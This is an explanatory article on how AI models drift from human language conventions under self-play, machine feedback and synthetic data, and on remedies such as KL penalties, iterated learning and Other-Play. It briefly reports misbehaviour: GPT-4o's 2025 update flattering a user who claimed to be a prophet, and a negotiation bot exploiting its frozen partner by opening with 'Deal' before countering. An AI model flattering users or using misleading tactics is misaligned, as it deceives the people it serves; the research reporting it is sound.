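# How AI models drift from human conventions when they learn from other machines, and whether human feedback can correct it

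## Conventions, and how learning from machines can change them

An AI model picks up human conventions, such as the meanings of English words, by training on what people have written and done. Developers increasingly train models on signals from other machines instead. Models play against copies of themselves, write answers for a program or another model to grade, and train on text that earlier models produced. This can make a model better at its task while its language, style of play or preferences move away from those that people share. Known cases range from the negotiating programs of 2017 to the reasoning models of 2026. In all of them, the practical question is whether human examples and judgements can return a model to human conventions.

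### What makes something a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account in a 1969 book, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, situations in which people gain by fitting their actions together and have more than one good way to do it. Driving is the usual example. Keeping right works if everyone else keeps right, and keeping left would have worked just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the definition in full. A regularity R in how a group behaves is a convention when:

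1. all members of the group follow R;
2. each of them expects the rest to follow it;
3. their preferences about how their actions might combine are roughly alike;
4. each wants the whole group to follow R, so long as no more than one person fails to;
5. each would want the whole group to follow some rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow together with R, so long as no more than one person failed to follow that one.

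Lewis also required common knowledge of all this: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

That is a lot to require of a neural network, but philosophers have loosened the definition. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention. He required only that the practice arose by historical accident and that the same people could have learned another, equally useful language with about the same effort. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, hesitate to call honeybee dances conventional for a related reason, since a bee may be unable to dance in any other way. A neural network meets Burge's condition, because it may well settle on something else if its training is restarted from different random numbers.

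A convention, in the sense that matters for machines, is a regularity that works because others follow it too, though a different one would have worked just as well. *Convention for One Thought* argues that even a single person can form conventions with their own past and future selves. A model that trains with copies of itself is in a similar position.

### A signalling game with ten words

Lewis explained meaning with a signalling game. Lepore and Stone illustrate this with the story of Paul Revere, in which the sexton of a Boston church sees how the British are coming and hangs up one lantern or two. One lantern for land and two for sea works exactly as well as the reverse, as long as the sexton and Revere use the same code. If they use opposite codes, the defenders go to the wrong place every time.

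In a game with ten objects and ten words, a speaker sees one object and sends one word, the listener picks an object, and both score a point if the pick is correct. A perfect code gives each object its own word. The first object can have any of the ten words, the second any of the remaining nine, and so on, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 perfect codes. People use one of them. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, trained pairs of agents on a game of this size and found that the agents consistently learned to solve it. The score does not favour the human code over the other 3,628,799.

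If a pair settled on a perfect code at random, each object would have a 1/10 chance of getting its human word, so the expected number of matches is 10 × 1/10 = 1. The pair would score 100% together, but either of them would score about 10% on average with a person. About 37% of the possible codes match the human one on no objects, and fewer than four in a thousand match it on at least half.

Some human data helps, but mostly with the words it covers. If examples fix four of the ten words, the other six can still be assigned in 6! = 720 ways. A random choice among these gets one more word right on average, for a total of five out of ten. Unlike a real language, this code has no patterns that would let a learner guess words it has not seen.

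The random choice is a simplification. *Emergent Communication* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions, the loss in such games (the quantity that training reduces) splits into two parts. One depends on how much the messages reveal about the object, and the other on how well the speaker and listener agree on how to read them. Neither depends on human usage. But training favours some codes over others, and these can differ from the ones humans favour. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) cite earlier evidence that machine codes break Zipf's law of abbreviation, the tendency of common words to be short. One in ten is therefore a baseline, and a real pair could do worse.

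### How models learn

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. It gets its general ability from pretraining, in which it predicts the next word across a huge body of mostly human writing. Developers then train it further, mainly with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate given examples. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely, with no example to copy. In the ten-word game, supervised fine-tuning on human examples teaches the model the human words for the objects those examples cover, while reinforcement learning on the score teaches it some code that works.

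Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fits the reward to people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model. Developers first fine-tune a model on about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. They then collect human choices between pairs of outputs (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts) and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

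People never see most of the outputs that the reward model scores, so even with human feedback, the AI model learns from people's judgments only indirectly. Lambert considers some over-optimisation against the reward model unavoidable. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it agree with users so readily that it congratulated one who claimed to be a god and a prophet.

Self-play is training in which a model's partners or opponents are copies of itself. Researchers test whether what the model learned depends on those copies by using cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers and score a point if they pull the same one. Partners who have trained together can match every time, while strangers match one time in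 ten. Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people, reasoning that an agent that cannot work with a separately trained version of itself is unlikely to work with a human.

### When leaving human practice is wanted

Human practice is not always the right target. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players gain nothing by agreeing on conventions. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, and Hu and colleagues grant that "inhuman" strategies may be a benefit in such games.

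Two-player zero-sum games differ mathematically from the signalling game. An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game guarantees its player a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. If one player's equilibrium strategy comes from one training run and the other's from another, the two are still in equilibrium. In the signalling game, combining players from two runs that each learned a perfect ten-word code lowers the score to about one in ten.

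A strange move in Go therefore does no harm if it is strong, but a strange word is a serious problem if somebody has to understand it. Many tasks have elements of both. Lowe and colleagues mention a robot that has to move an object efficiently, but also predictably enough that people do not stumble over it.

### Where the human signal drops out

Training can lose touch with people by three routes.

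One way learning from machines can change a model's conventions is through its training partner. In self-play, a message or move succeeds if a copy of the model responds well to it, regardless of how a person would respond.

The judge can also be a machine. In RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model makes the choices that people make in RLHF. A verifiable reward removes the judge's taste, because an automatic check establishes only whether, for example, the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and a check on the answer doesn't constrain how that chain of thought is worded.

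The last is the training text. Synthetic data is training data that a model produced. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher has drifted, the student can copy the drift without playing a game or earning a reward.

The recipes Lambert collects show how common these routes have become. InstructGPT began with mostly human-written examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, began with about a million examples, mainly synthetic, from models such as GPT-4o, and ended with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained R1 first on more than 100,000 worked solutions from an earlier model shaped by reinforcement learning, then on verifiable rewards. It then used the resulting model to generate most of a further set of about 800,000 examples. The human signal weakens across these recipes but doesn't disappear, because people still chose the problems and filtered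 the data.

### Three kinds of language drift

Language drift is the movement of a model's language away from human usage. Lazaridou and colleagues used a picture game to distinguish kinds of drift. A speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener has to pick the right one. A speaker that learned by self-play alone, with no English, succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it had trained with, but only 50% of the time with human listeners, the rate expected from guessing.

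Speakers that started from English drifted in less obvious ways:

- **Structural drift** is loss of fluency and grammar. One speaker produced "it is camping camping", and went on repeating the word.
- **Semantic drift** is a change in what words stand for. One speaker used "tree" for the ground.
- **Pragmatic drift** is a gap between how a person reads a message and how the speaker's trained partner reads it. One speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess, but the partner picked correctly, perhaps because the two had come to use the sentence for a yellow hat.

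Automatic measures can detect bad grammar and descriptions that do not fit the picture. Pragmatic drift is harder to detect because every message may be good English and true. Lazaridou and colleagues isolated it by letting a machine speaker choose only among captions that people had written. When training adjusted only how the speaker chose captions, the machine listener succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When training also adjusted how both agents processed the images, the machine listener's success rate rose to 96% and the human listeners' rate fell slightly, to 88%, even though people had written every caption.

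### The penalty for leaving a human anchor

The usual defence is to charge the model for moving away from a human anchor, which is a model fitted to human behaviour. That requires a measure of distance, and the standard one is the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over all possible outputs x. It is zero when P and Q are equal.

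Suppose the anchor gives the human word for an object a probability of 0.91 and each of nine other words 0.01. A model that gives the same probabilities has a divergence of zero from the anchor. A model that gives 0.91 to one of the nine other words and 0.01 to each remaining word, including the human one, has a divergence of 0.9 × ln 91, or about 4.1.

Training then looks for the model π that maximises

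E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

averaged over the prompts. Here x is a prompt, y is the output that the model π gives, r is the reward and π_ref is the anchor. The first term is the expected reward, and it pushes the model towards whatever scores well. The second term pulls it back towards the anchor, and the weight β sets how hard.

Lambert derives the best possible answer to this problem:

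π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, and they keep exactly the proportions they had in the anchor. So in principle even a tiny β settles a tie among equally good codes in favour of the human one.

The human convention is at risk when the two words no longer earn equal reward. In the example above, the human word is 91 times as likely as a private word under the anchor. The private word becomes equally likely once it earns about 4.5β more reward, which is less than half a point when β is 0.1. Self-play can create such a gap by itself, because a private word earns more reward as soon as the partner has adapted to it.

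The penalty is also heavy when the model produces things the anchor hardly ever would, but light when the model merely stops using part of the human range. If people use two words equally often and the model keeps only one, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.7. A model can therefore stay near its anchor and still have a much narrower range than the people it learned from.

In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues found that the penalty did much more to keep messages grammatical than to keep them understandable to people. Before any reward training, human listeners understood the captioning model about 78% of the time. This fell to 62% after reward training without the penalty, and to 69% with it. A separate language model gave the unpenalised messages an average log probability of −442, compared with about −12 with the penalty and −9 before reward training (closer to zero means more ordinary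 English).

The anchor must also reflect human conventions for this to work. Developers usually use the fine-tuned model as the reference, or sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. If machine text shaped that model, the penalty keeps the new model close to machine conventions. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Lambert says this is because training runs have grown longer, verifiable rewards are harder to over-optimise, and the model can explore more freely without the penalty.

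### Testing a correction

When people find that a model has drifted, they can give it human examples or reward it for human-like behaviour. Three tests determine whether this worked.

The easiest test to pass is whether the behaviour stops where people gave feedback. Lowe and colleagues let agents settle on a private code in the ten-word game, then trained them on human examples for four of the words, which the agents learned.

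In the same trial, words missing from the human examples kept their private meanings. Some of these now conflicted with the human meanings, so different words referred to the same object and the code no longer solved the game. Agents that saw the human examples before self-play did better, because self-play then filled in the missing words without contradicting the known ones.

Correcting a model can even make it worse in situations the correction didn't cover. Lambert reports a 2025 street navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues that trained models with directions like "north" and tested them with directions like "left". Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. The experiment tested a skill rather than a convention, but supervised fine-tuning is also the obvious way to teach a model human usage.

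**Does drift return after further training?** Lowe and colleagues alternated human data with self-play in a game where agents described photographs in English. Performance in English usually dropped after a round of self-play and recovered with the next round of human data. Such losses may depend on how much the new training changes the model. In work by Shenfeld and colleagues that Lambert summarises, the amount a model forgot of its earlier tasks closely followed the KL divergence between the model before and after the new training, measured on the new task alone (R² = 0.96). If corrections behave like other learned skills, they are most at risk when later training changes the model a lot.

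## Negotiation and translation agents whose English drifted

In 2017, a group from Facebook AI Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology trained programs to negotiate in English, and found that the programs' English deteriorated when they practised with each other. The press reported this as a secret machine language. Over the next few years, other researchers recreated the problem in games where they could measure the drift and try to stop it. Their models were tiny by present standards, but developers of today's language models still use several of the same remedies.

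### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) asked two negotiators to divide a pool of five to seven items. Each had private point values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole pool, but the values overlapped enough that the two could not both score 10. The negotiators exchanged messages in English, and then each entered the split they thought they had agreed on. If the entries differed or there was no deal, both scored zero.

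In the first of two training stages, a neural network learned to imitate people. Lewis and colleagues paid crowd workers to play the game with one another, collected 5,808 dialogues, and trained the network to predict each word from the words before it and the speaker's point values. The network then wrote fluent English but negotiated badly because it compromised too readily.

In the second stage, the model practised against a copy of itself with reinforcement learning. Its score for each dialogue depended only on the items it won. The reward was that score compared with a running average, and it counted most for the words near the end of the dialogue. When both copies learned this way, their language diverged from human language.

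The researchers limited the drift in two ways. They trained only one copy and froze its partner. The frozen partner responded to words only as it had learned to from the human dialogues, so a new use for a word increased the learner's reward only if the partner already happened to respond well to it. The researchers also trained the learner to imitate the human dialogues once after every four reinforcement learning updates.

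With both measures in place, the model's English stayed close to people's. Its perplexity on human messages, roughly the number of words it was choosing between at each point, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this rise may reflect a change in what the model said rather than worse English.

The frozen partner was still a machine, though, and the model learned to exploit its weaknesses. Self-play raised the model's average score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.1, but lowered its average against people from 4.7 to 4.3. With people, it scored slightly higher on the deals it closed (6.4 against 6.2), but it reached a deal in only 67.3% of negotiations, down from 76.5%. The models trained or programmed to maximise their score tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often preferred to walk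 away with nothing.

The strongest version, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message, would open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. This looks like pragmatic drift. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model learned to expect these words to make its offer more likely to be accepted, because in the human dialogues, messages that open this way usually come at the end, and the partner rarely negotiates further. Human partners found this habit frustrating.

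### The story that Facebook shut the bots down

The garbled English that made the project famous comes from an exchange between two agents, Bob and Alice, that the magazine Fast Co. Design printed in July 2017. It does not appear in the paper. In the exchange, as reproduced by the fact-checking site Snopes, Bob's line is "I can can I I everything else", and Alice's is "Balls have zero to me", followed by a long run of "to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the agents were not rewarded for sticking to English. Batra also explained that repetition could carry meaning. For example, saying a word five times might be a request for five of an item.

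By the end of the month, several outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut the chatbots down in alarm. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

The headlines correctly reported that the agents' English had drifted and that the researchers had stopped some experiments, but they were wrong about the reason. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that there had been no panic and that nobody had shut the project down. The team wanted bots that could talk with people, so it stopped the runs in which the English had drifted and used established techniques to reward proper English. Facebook had already explained in a public post in June that it froze the second model because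 the agents otherwise developed their own language for negotiating.

In a post on 31 July, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", according to the Indian news site BOOM. Netimperative also quotes Batra's point that research on agents that invent languages goes back decades, and reports that the negotiating agents never went into production.

### Measuring the drift in a translation game

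*Deal or No Deal?* mentions in one sentence that the two learning copies drifted, but gives no figure. Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there is no single right thing to say. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, avoided this problem by turning translation into a game. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second agent, which sees only the English, translates it into German.

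Both agents began as ordinary translators, trained on transcripts of TED talks. They then trained together on a set of about 30,000 picture captions, using only the French and German versions. The second agent learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it received. The first agent's reward was

R = log p_B(German caption | English message),

the log probability that the second agent, B, gave to the correct German. The captions also exist in English, and Lee and colleagues held those versions back to check how far the messages had moved from what a person would write. The two agents aren't copies of each other, but they adapt to each other much as copies do in self-play.

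The scores below are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The fluency penalty in this table comes from a language model trained on Wikipedia text.

| Training of the agents | English messages | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
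| Task reward and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and fluency penalty | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward, fluency penalty and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When the agents were trained on the task reward alone, the German improved by about 8 points while the English lost more than half its score. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times. The second agent still produced the German for "man". In one run, the agents used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", although no training example linked the two words. Repetition alone cannot explain the fall in the English score, because Lee and colleagues had capped each message at the length of the French sentence.

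Their first remedy was to add the message's log probability under a separate English language model:

R = log p_B(German caption | English message) + β_LM · log p_LM(English message).

This restored much of the grammar. But it is weaker than a penalty for drifting from a human anchor that receives the same input as the agent. The language model scores the English without access to the French, so a fluent sentence about the wrong subject gets no extra penalty. Lee and colleagues give the made-up example of "democracy is a political system" as a message that stands for two elephants and a lion.

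Word counts show the same weakness. When the human English contained an adjective, the agent trained on the task reward alone produced that adjective 32% of the time. Adding the fluency penalty lowered this to 21%. The agent trained with the penalty wrote a nearly grammatical sentence about the old man but left out that the jacket was black.

The second remedy also rewarded English messages for fitting their pictures, as scored by a model trained to match captions with images. Adjectives recovered to 33%, and verbs rose from 18% to 26%. The English message again described the jacket as black. With the fluency penalty alone, substitutions like "punk" still occurred occasionally, but Lee and colleagues saw none once they added images.

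The images raised BLEU scores much less than the fluency penalty did. They added about two points when the language model was trained on Wikipedia text, and about one when it was trained on picture captions, where the English reached its best score of 26.24. Without a fluency penalty, the images barely helped. BLEU mostly measures surface form, so the evidence that images preserved the meaning comes more from the word counts and examples than from these scores.

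### Seeded iterated learning

Both remedies need something extra, either a language model or a set of pictures. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a method that needs only the pretrained agents and the game. They took the idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner who hears few examples picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions. If drifted language is irregular, an agent that learns briefly from a drifted one should pick up the useful parts and leave out much of the drift.

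In the translation game, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the two pretrained translators as the students.
2. Copy both students to make two teachers.
3. Train the teachers together on the game for 4,000 steps. They get better at the task, and their English begins to drift.
4. Have the French-to-English teacher translate the training sentences, taking its most probable word each time.
5. Train the French-to-English student to imitate these translations, for only 200 steps.
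6. Hold that student fixed, and train the English-to-German student for 300 steps on the English it produces.
7. Return to step 2 with the updated students, and repeat until the task score stops improving.

The method is "seeded" because the students start from a model trained on human language, whereas earlier work on iterated learning used new learners with no language. The length of each phase matters. In a smaller signalling game, Lu and colleagues found that a short teaching phase left too little time to learn the task, while a long one produced teachers that had already drifted.

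The table compares the method with plain self-play and with self-play mixed with human data. The last column shows how often an image-matching model picked the right picture out of 20 based on the English message. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Training of the agents | English messages | Final German | Picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
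| Only the German translator learns | 29.39 | 22.02 | 21.9% |
| Plain self-play | 14.5 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Plain self-play, message length capped | 23.41 | 26.94 | 18.9% |
| Self-play mixed with human data, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Self-play mixed with human data, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Plain self-play again halved the English score, though much of that loss disappeared when Lu and colleagues capped message length. Many of the drifted messages ended in long strings of full stops. Seeded iterated learning kept the English at its starting level and produced the best German.

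Seeded iterated learning scored less than a point higher in German than the simpler method of mixing in human data, and its English was no better. Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of captions. When they could see the French, they preferred seeded iterated learning to plain self-play 88% of the time. Their preferences among seeded iterated learning, mixed training and the original translators were not statistically significant.

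In most rounds, an independent language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to that of the teacher the student had just imitated, so the short lessons seemed to remove some drift. When Lu and colleagues stopped the lessons partway and continued with plain self-play, the English score began to drop at once while the German kept improving. The lessons had held the drift back without making the agents less prone to it.

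The appendix to the same paper relates the fluency penalty to mixing in human data. Let Q be the distribution of human text and P the model's. The KL divergence between them depends on the order:

D(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[log Q] − E_Q[log P],

D(P ‖ Q) = E_P[log P] − E_P[log Q].

Only the last term in the first line depends on the model, and supervised training on human data reduces it by giving human sentences a higher probability. In the second line, the last term is the fluency penalty, which measures whether people would write what the model writes, and the remaining term rewards the model for varied output. Training on human data therefore penalises the model for losing things that people say, but the fluency penalty does not. When Lu and colleagues tried the full second divergence as a penalty, it did worse than plain self-play on both scores, which they attributed to the variety term.

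Mixing in human data also had a weakness. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for longer and found that the English of the mixed agents suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human data more weight only delayed this. Around the time of the collapse, the human data and the game began to push the model's parameters in opposing directions. The researchers then added human data to the teachers' training and trained the students only by imitation, which avoided the collapse and gave the best final English score of the methods they compared.

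Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, replaced the lessons with something much cheaper. Alongside the model's parameters θ, their method keeps a moving average θ̄, which it updates after every training step:

θ̄ ← (1 − η)θ + ηθ̄,

with η at 0.99 in the translation game. At long intervals, it resets the model to the average and the average to the original pretrained model. The model loses a little of what it has learned at each reset and quickly regains it.

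In a version of the translation game with newer networks, plain reinforcement learning scored 29.6 for English and 33.2 for German. Adding a KL penalty raised the English score only to 30.8. Elastic Reset scored 36.3 for English and 32.9 for German, and its English matched that of a translator whose English was frozen throughout. Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested a seven-billion-parameter chatbot trained on human votes for technical answers. Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty cut the share of programming problems the chatbot solved at the first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%, while Elastic Reset kept it at 11.0%.

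The same experiments cast doubt on seeded iterated learning. Noukhovitch and colleagues tuned it extensively and consulted its inventors, but it scored 27.3 for English and 28.2 for German, worse than plain reinforcement learning on both. They used a different kind of network and way of training on the reward, which may explain the discrepancy from the original result, but that result does not seem to carry over easily.

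### Choosing among sentences from a fixed model

BLEU and language-model scores are proxies for human judgement. Lazaridou and colleagues tested their speakers directly with people, collecting 400 judgements for each speaker in the picture game. Reward training made the captioning model harder for people to understand, even with the KL penalty, as the earlier figures showed. When the speaker was instead trained on captioning alongside the game, listeners succeeded 69% to 71% of the time, compared with 78% before any reward training.

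The best speakers were rerankers. A reranker draws 20 candidate captions from a captioning model and picks one to send. The reward trains the part that picks, while the captioning model stays frozen. One kind, the noisy channel reranker, chooses a sentence s with probability proportional to

p(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target picture).

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the right picture after reading s. The second is the probability the captioner assigns to s as a description of that picture. Human listeners succeeded 86% of the time with this speaker, compared with 87% for a program that had access to human captions of both pictures and sent the caption that overlapped least with those of the wrong picture.

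Rerankers drift little because the reward does not train the model that writes the sentences, so that model forgets no English. Choosing among 20 candidates also limits the drift. A sentence can be chosen only if it is among the candidates, and the chance of that is at most 20 times its chance in a single draw. No sentence can therefore become more than 20 times as likely, which keeps the KL divergence from the captioner's samples below ln 20, or about 3. In the earlier example of a private word with an anchor probability of 0.01, picking from 20 draws could raise that probability to at most 0.18.

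A reranker can still choose bad sentences. The speaker that used "tree" for the ground was a reranker that gave no weight to the captioner's own probabilities. It succeeded 92% of the time with the machine listener it had trained with but 81% of the time with people, a sign of pragmatic drift. The noisy channel reranker had no such gap (83% with the machine, 86% with people), perhaps because it compares each sentence with the two pictures separately.

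Rerankers that chose among captions written by people did even better, and one reached 93% with human listeners. But as the example of Mike's hat showed, the speaker and listener can develop a private way of interpreting sentences even when the sentences are fixed.

To limit this, Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions in advance and then froze it, much as the negotiation researchers had frozen the partner. When this listener supplied the reward, the reranker that had shown the gap scored 86% with people, up from 81%, and reward training with a KL penalty rose from 69% to 75%. The speaker that practised captioning alongside the game slipped from 71% to 68%.

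Reranking works only if the frozen model's samples include a good one. A captioner usually produces one because it takes the picture as input. Lazaridou and colleagues expected the method to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples might not fit the situation at all.

### Present-day language models in the same games

The agents in these early experiments were trained on little English beyond a few thousand dialogues, talks or captions. Current language models are trained on far more human language, and they can learn a new code from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) used this ability to compare the codes that people and models settle on.

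Players learned made-up words such as "watopo" for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. They then took turns naming a picture for a partner, who had to find it among four. Fifteen pairs were two people, 15 were two players run by the language model Llama 3 70B, and 15 were a person and the model. Players could change the words as they went along, and the model's prompt included its current vocabulary.

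Pairs of people improved from 52% to 80% over four rounds. Pairs of models coordinated in the first round and then stopped improving. The models' words were longer, and only 62% of their labels were unique, compared with 84% for people. Models more often gave several pictures the same name and relied on context to tell them apart.

Mixed pairs developed vocabularies closer to the human ones in length, uniqueness and variety. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was more flexible than the person, and argue for training methods that include interaction with people. However, the mixed pairs had the lowest communication success, at about 66%. A person produced half the labels during play, so some of the similarity may come from the person's own vocabulary. Because the model's parameters never changed, the experiment shows only how a model adapts within one conversation, not whether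 training with people would have a lasting effect.

Current models that play such games in ordinary English have a different problem, which is that they tend not to form local conventions with their partner. People who refer to the same thing repeatedly soon shorten its name, so that "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" becomes "the patio". *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that none of the off-the-shelf language models it tested did this over six repetitions. Further training on examples of people shortening references, taken from television scripts, made the models' messages shorter and more consistent. People still did better, shortening their messages to an average of 17.3 characters.

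Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, taught a model to form such conventions by having it play a picture-guessing game with another model. The speaker, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, described one of four pictures to a machine listener, and each picture came up five times per game. In each turn, the speaker wrote four descriptions and the listener guessed from each. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had worked over any that was longer or had failed.

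The trained speaker's conventions worked with people. During a game with photographs, its messages to human listeners became 41% shorter while their success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Vaduguru and colleagues needed no further human data for the photograph speaker, but they first had to adapt the tangram model using descriptions people had written.

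This is training between machines, as in 2017, but people could follow the result. The set-up resembles the earlier remedies in that the listener did not learn alongside the speaker, and the speaker learned by comparing sentences that a pretrained model had already produced. The negotiators developed their code over thousands of conversations that no human partner had seen, whereas the new speaker shortens its descriptions during the game, so a human listener has read every message that led up to the short one.

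Both parts of the training signal, success and brevity, mattered. Vaduguru and colleagues trained one speaker for success alone. It was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% over a game. Another, trained only for brevity, wrote short messages that listeners found harder to match to the right picture.

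## Self-taught partners in Hanabi and Overcooked

Unlike the negotiating and translating agents, which started from human English and moved away from it, agents that learn a cooperative game purely by self-play start with no human conventions and develop their own. Researchers have studied this mainly in Hanabi, a card game that depends on hints, and Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In both games, agents that work very well with copies of themselves often do badly with people.

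### A hint with an agreed meaning

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees the partner's hand but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards, and together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack with a 5. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit. It scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but under the usual rule it scores zero if it loses all three lives.

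Suppose the green stack holds only a 1. Alice hints "green" about one of Bob's cards. Bob has had no other hints and can see no other green cards. Nine green cards are unaccounted for: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a 5. Only a 2 would fit, so the card has a 2/9 chance (about 22%) of being playable. But if Alice and Bob have agreed to hint a colour only when the card is playable, Bob can play it safely. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call the literal content of a hint grounded information, to distinguish it from what players infer through a convention.

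Other conventions would work too, such as using "green" to mean "play your newest card", whatever the card's colour. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) mention self-taught agents that used "red" or "yellow" this way, which no human partner would immediately understand.

### Other-Play

In their work on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues measured how well agents that use such codes play with unfamiliar partners. They trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method of the time, the Simplified Action Decoder, using four network designs and three training runs of each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

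Other-Play makes use of the fact that Hanabi's rules treat all five colours alike. In each training game, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player, so that one player's red may be the other's blue. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling of the colours, one of 5! = 120. A code that gives red and blue different meanings now fails in training, because the partner may see blue where the player sees red.

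In a variant of the lever game, nine of the ten levers still earn 1 point if both players pull the same one, but the tenth is worth only 0.9. Agents trained by self-play each settle on one of the nine better levers, so two that trained separately match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Other-Play agents all choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out without prior agreement.

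In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Training agents to also predict whether their own cards were playable raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without Other-Play and to 22.07 with it.

Other-Play rules out only conventions that treat interchangeable things differently, so some private conventions survive. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This works under any relabelling of the colours, but no stranger would guess it. Conventions based on numbers also survive, because a 1 must be played before a 2 and so the numbers are not interchangeable. In later experiments, Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents consistently used number hints to tell a partner to play a card. When the Other-Play agents played with an agent that used colour hints for this purpose, they averaged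 only 4.05 points.

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the points they had already scored in games where they lost all three lives. This happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. On identical decks, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two.

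The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but it scored 9.15 with people. Cross-play between such similar agents can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent will do with humans.

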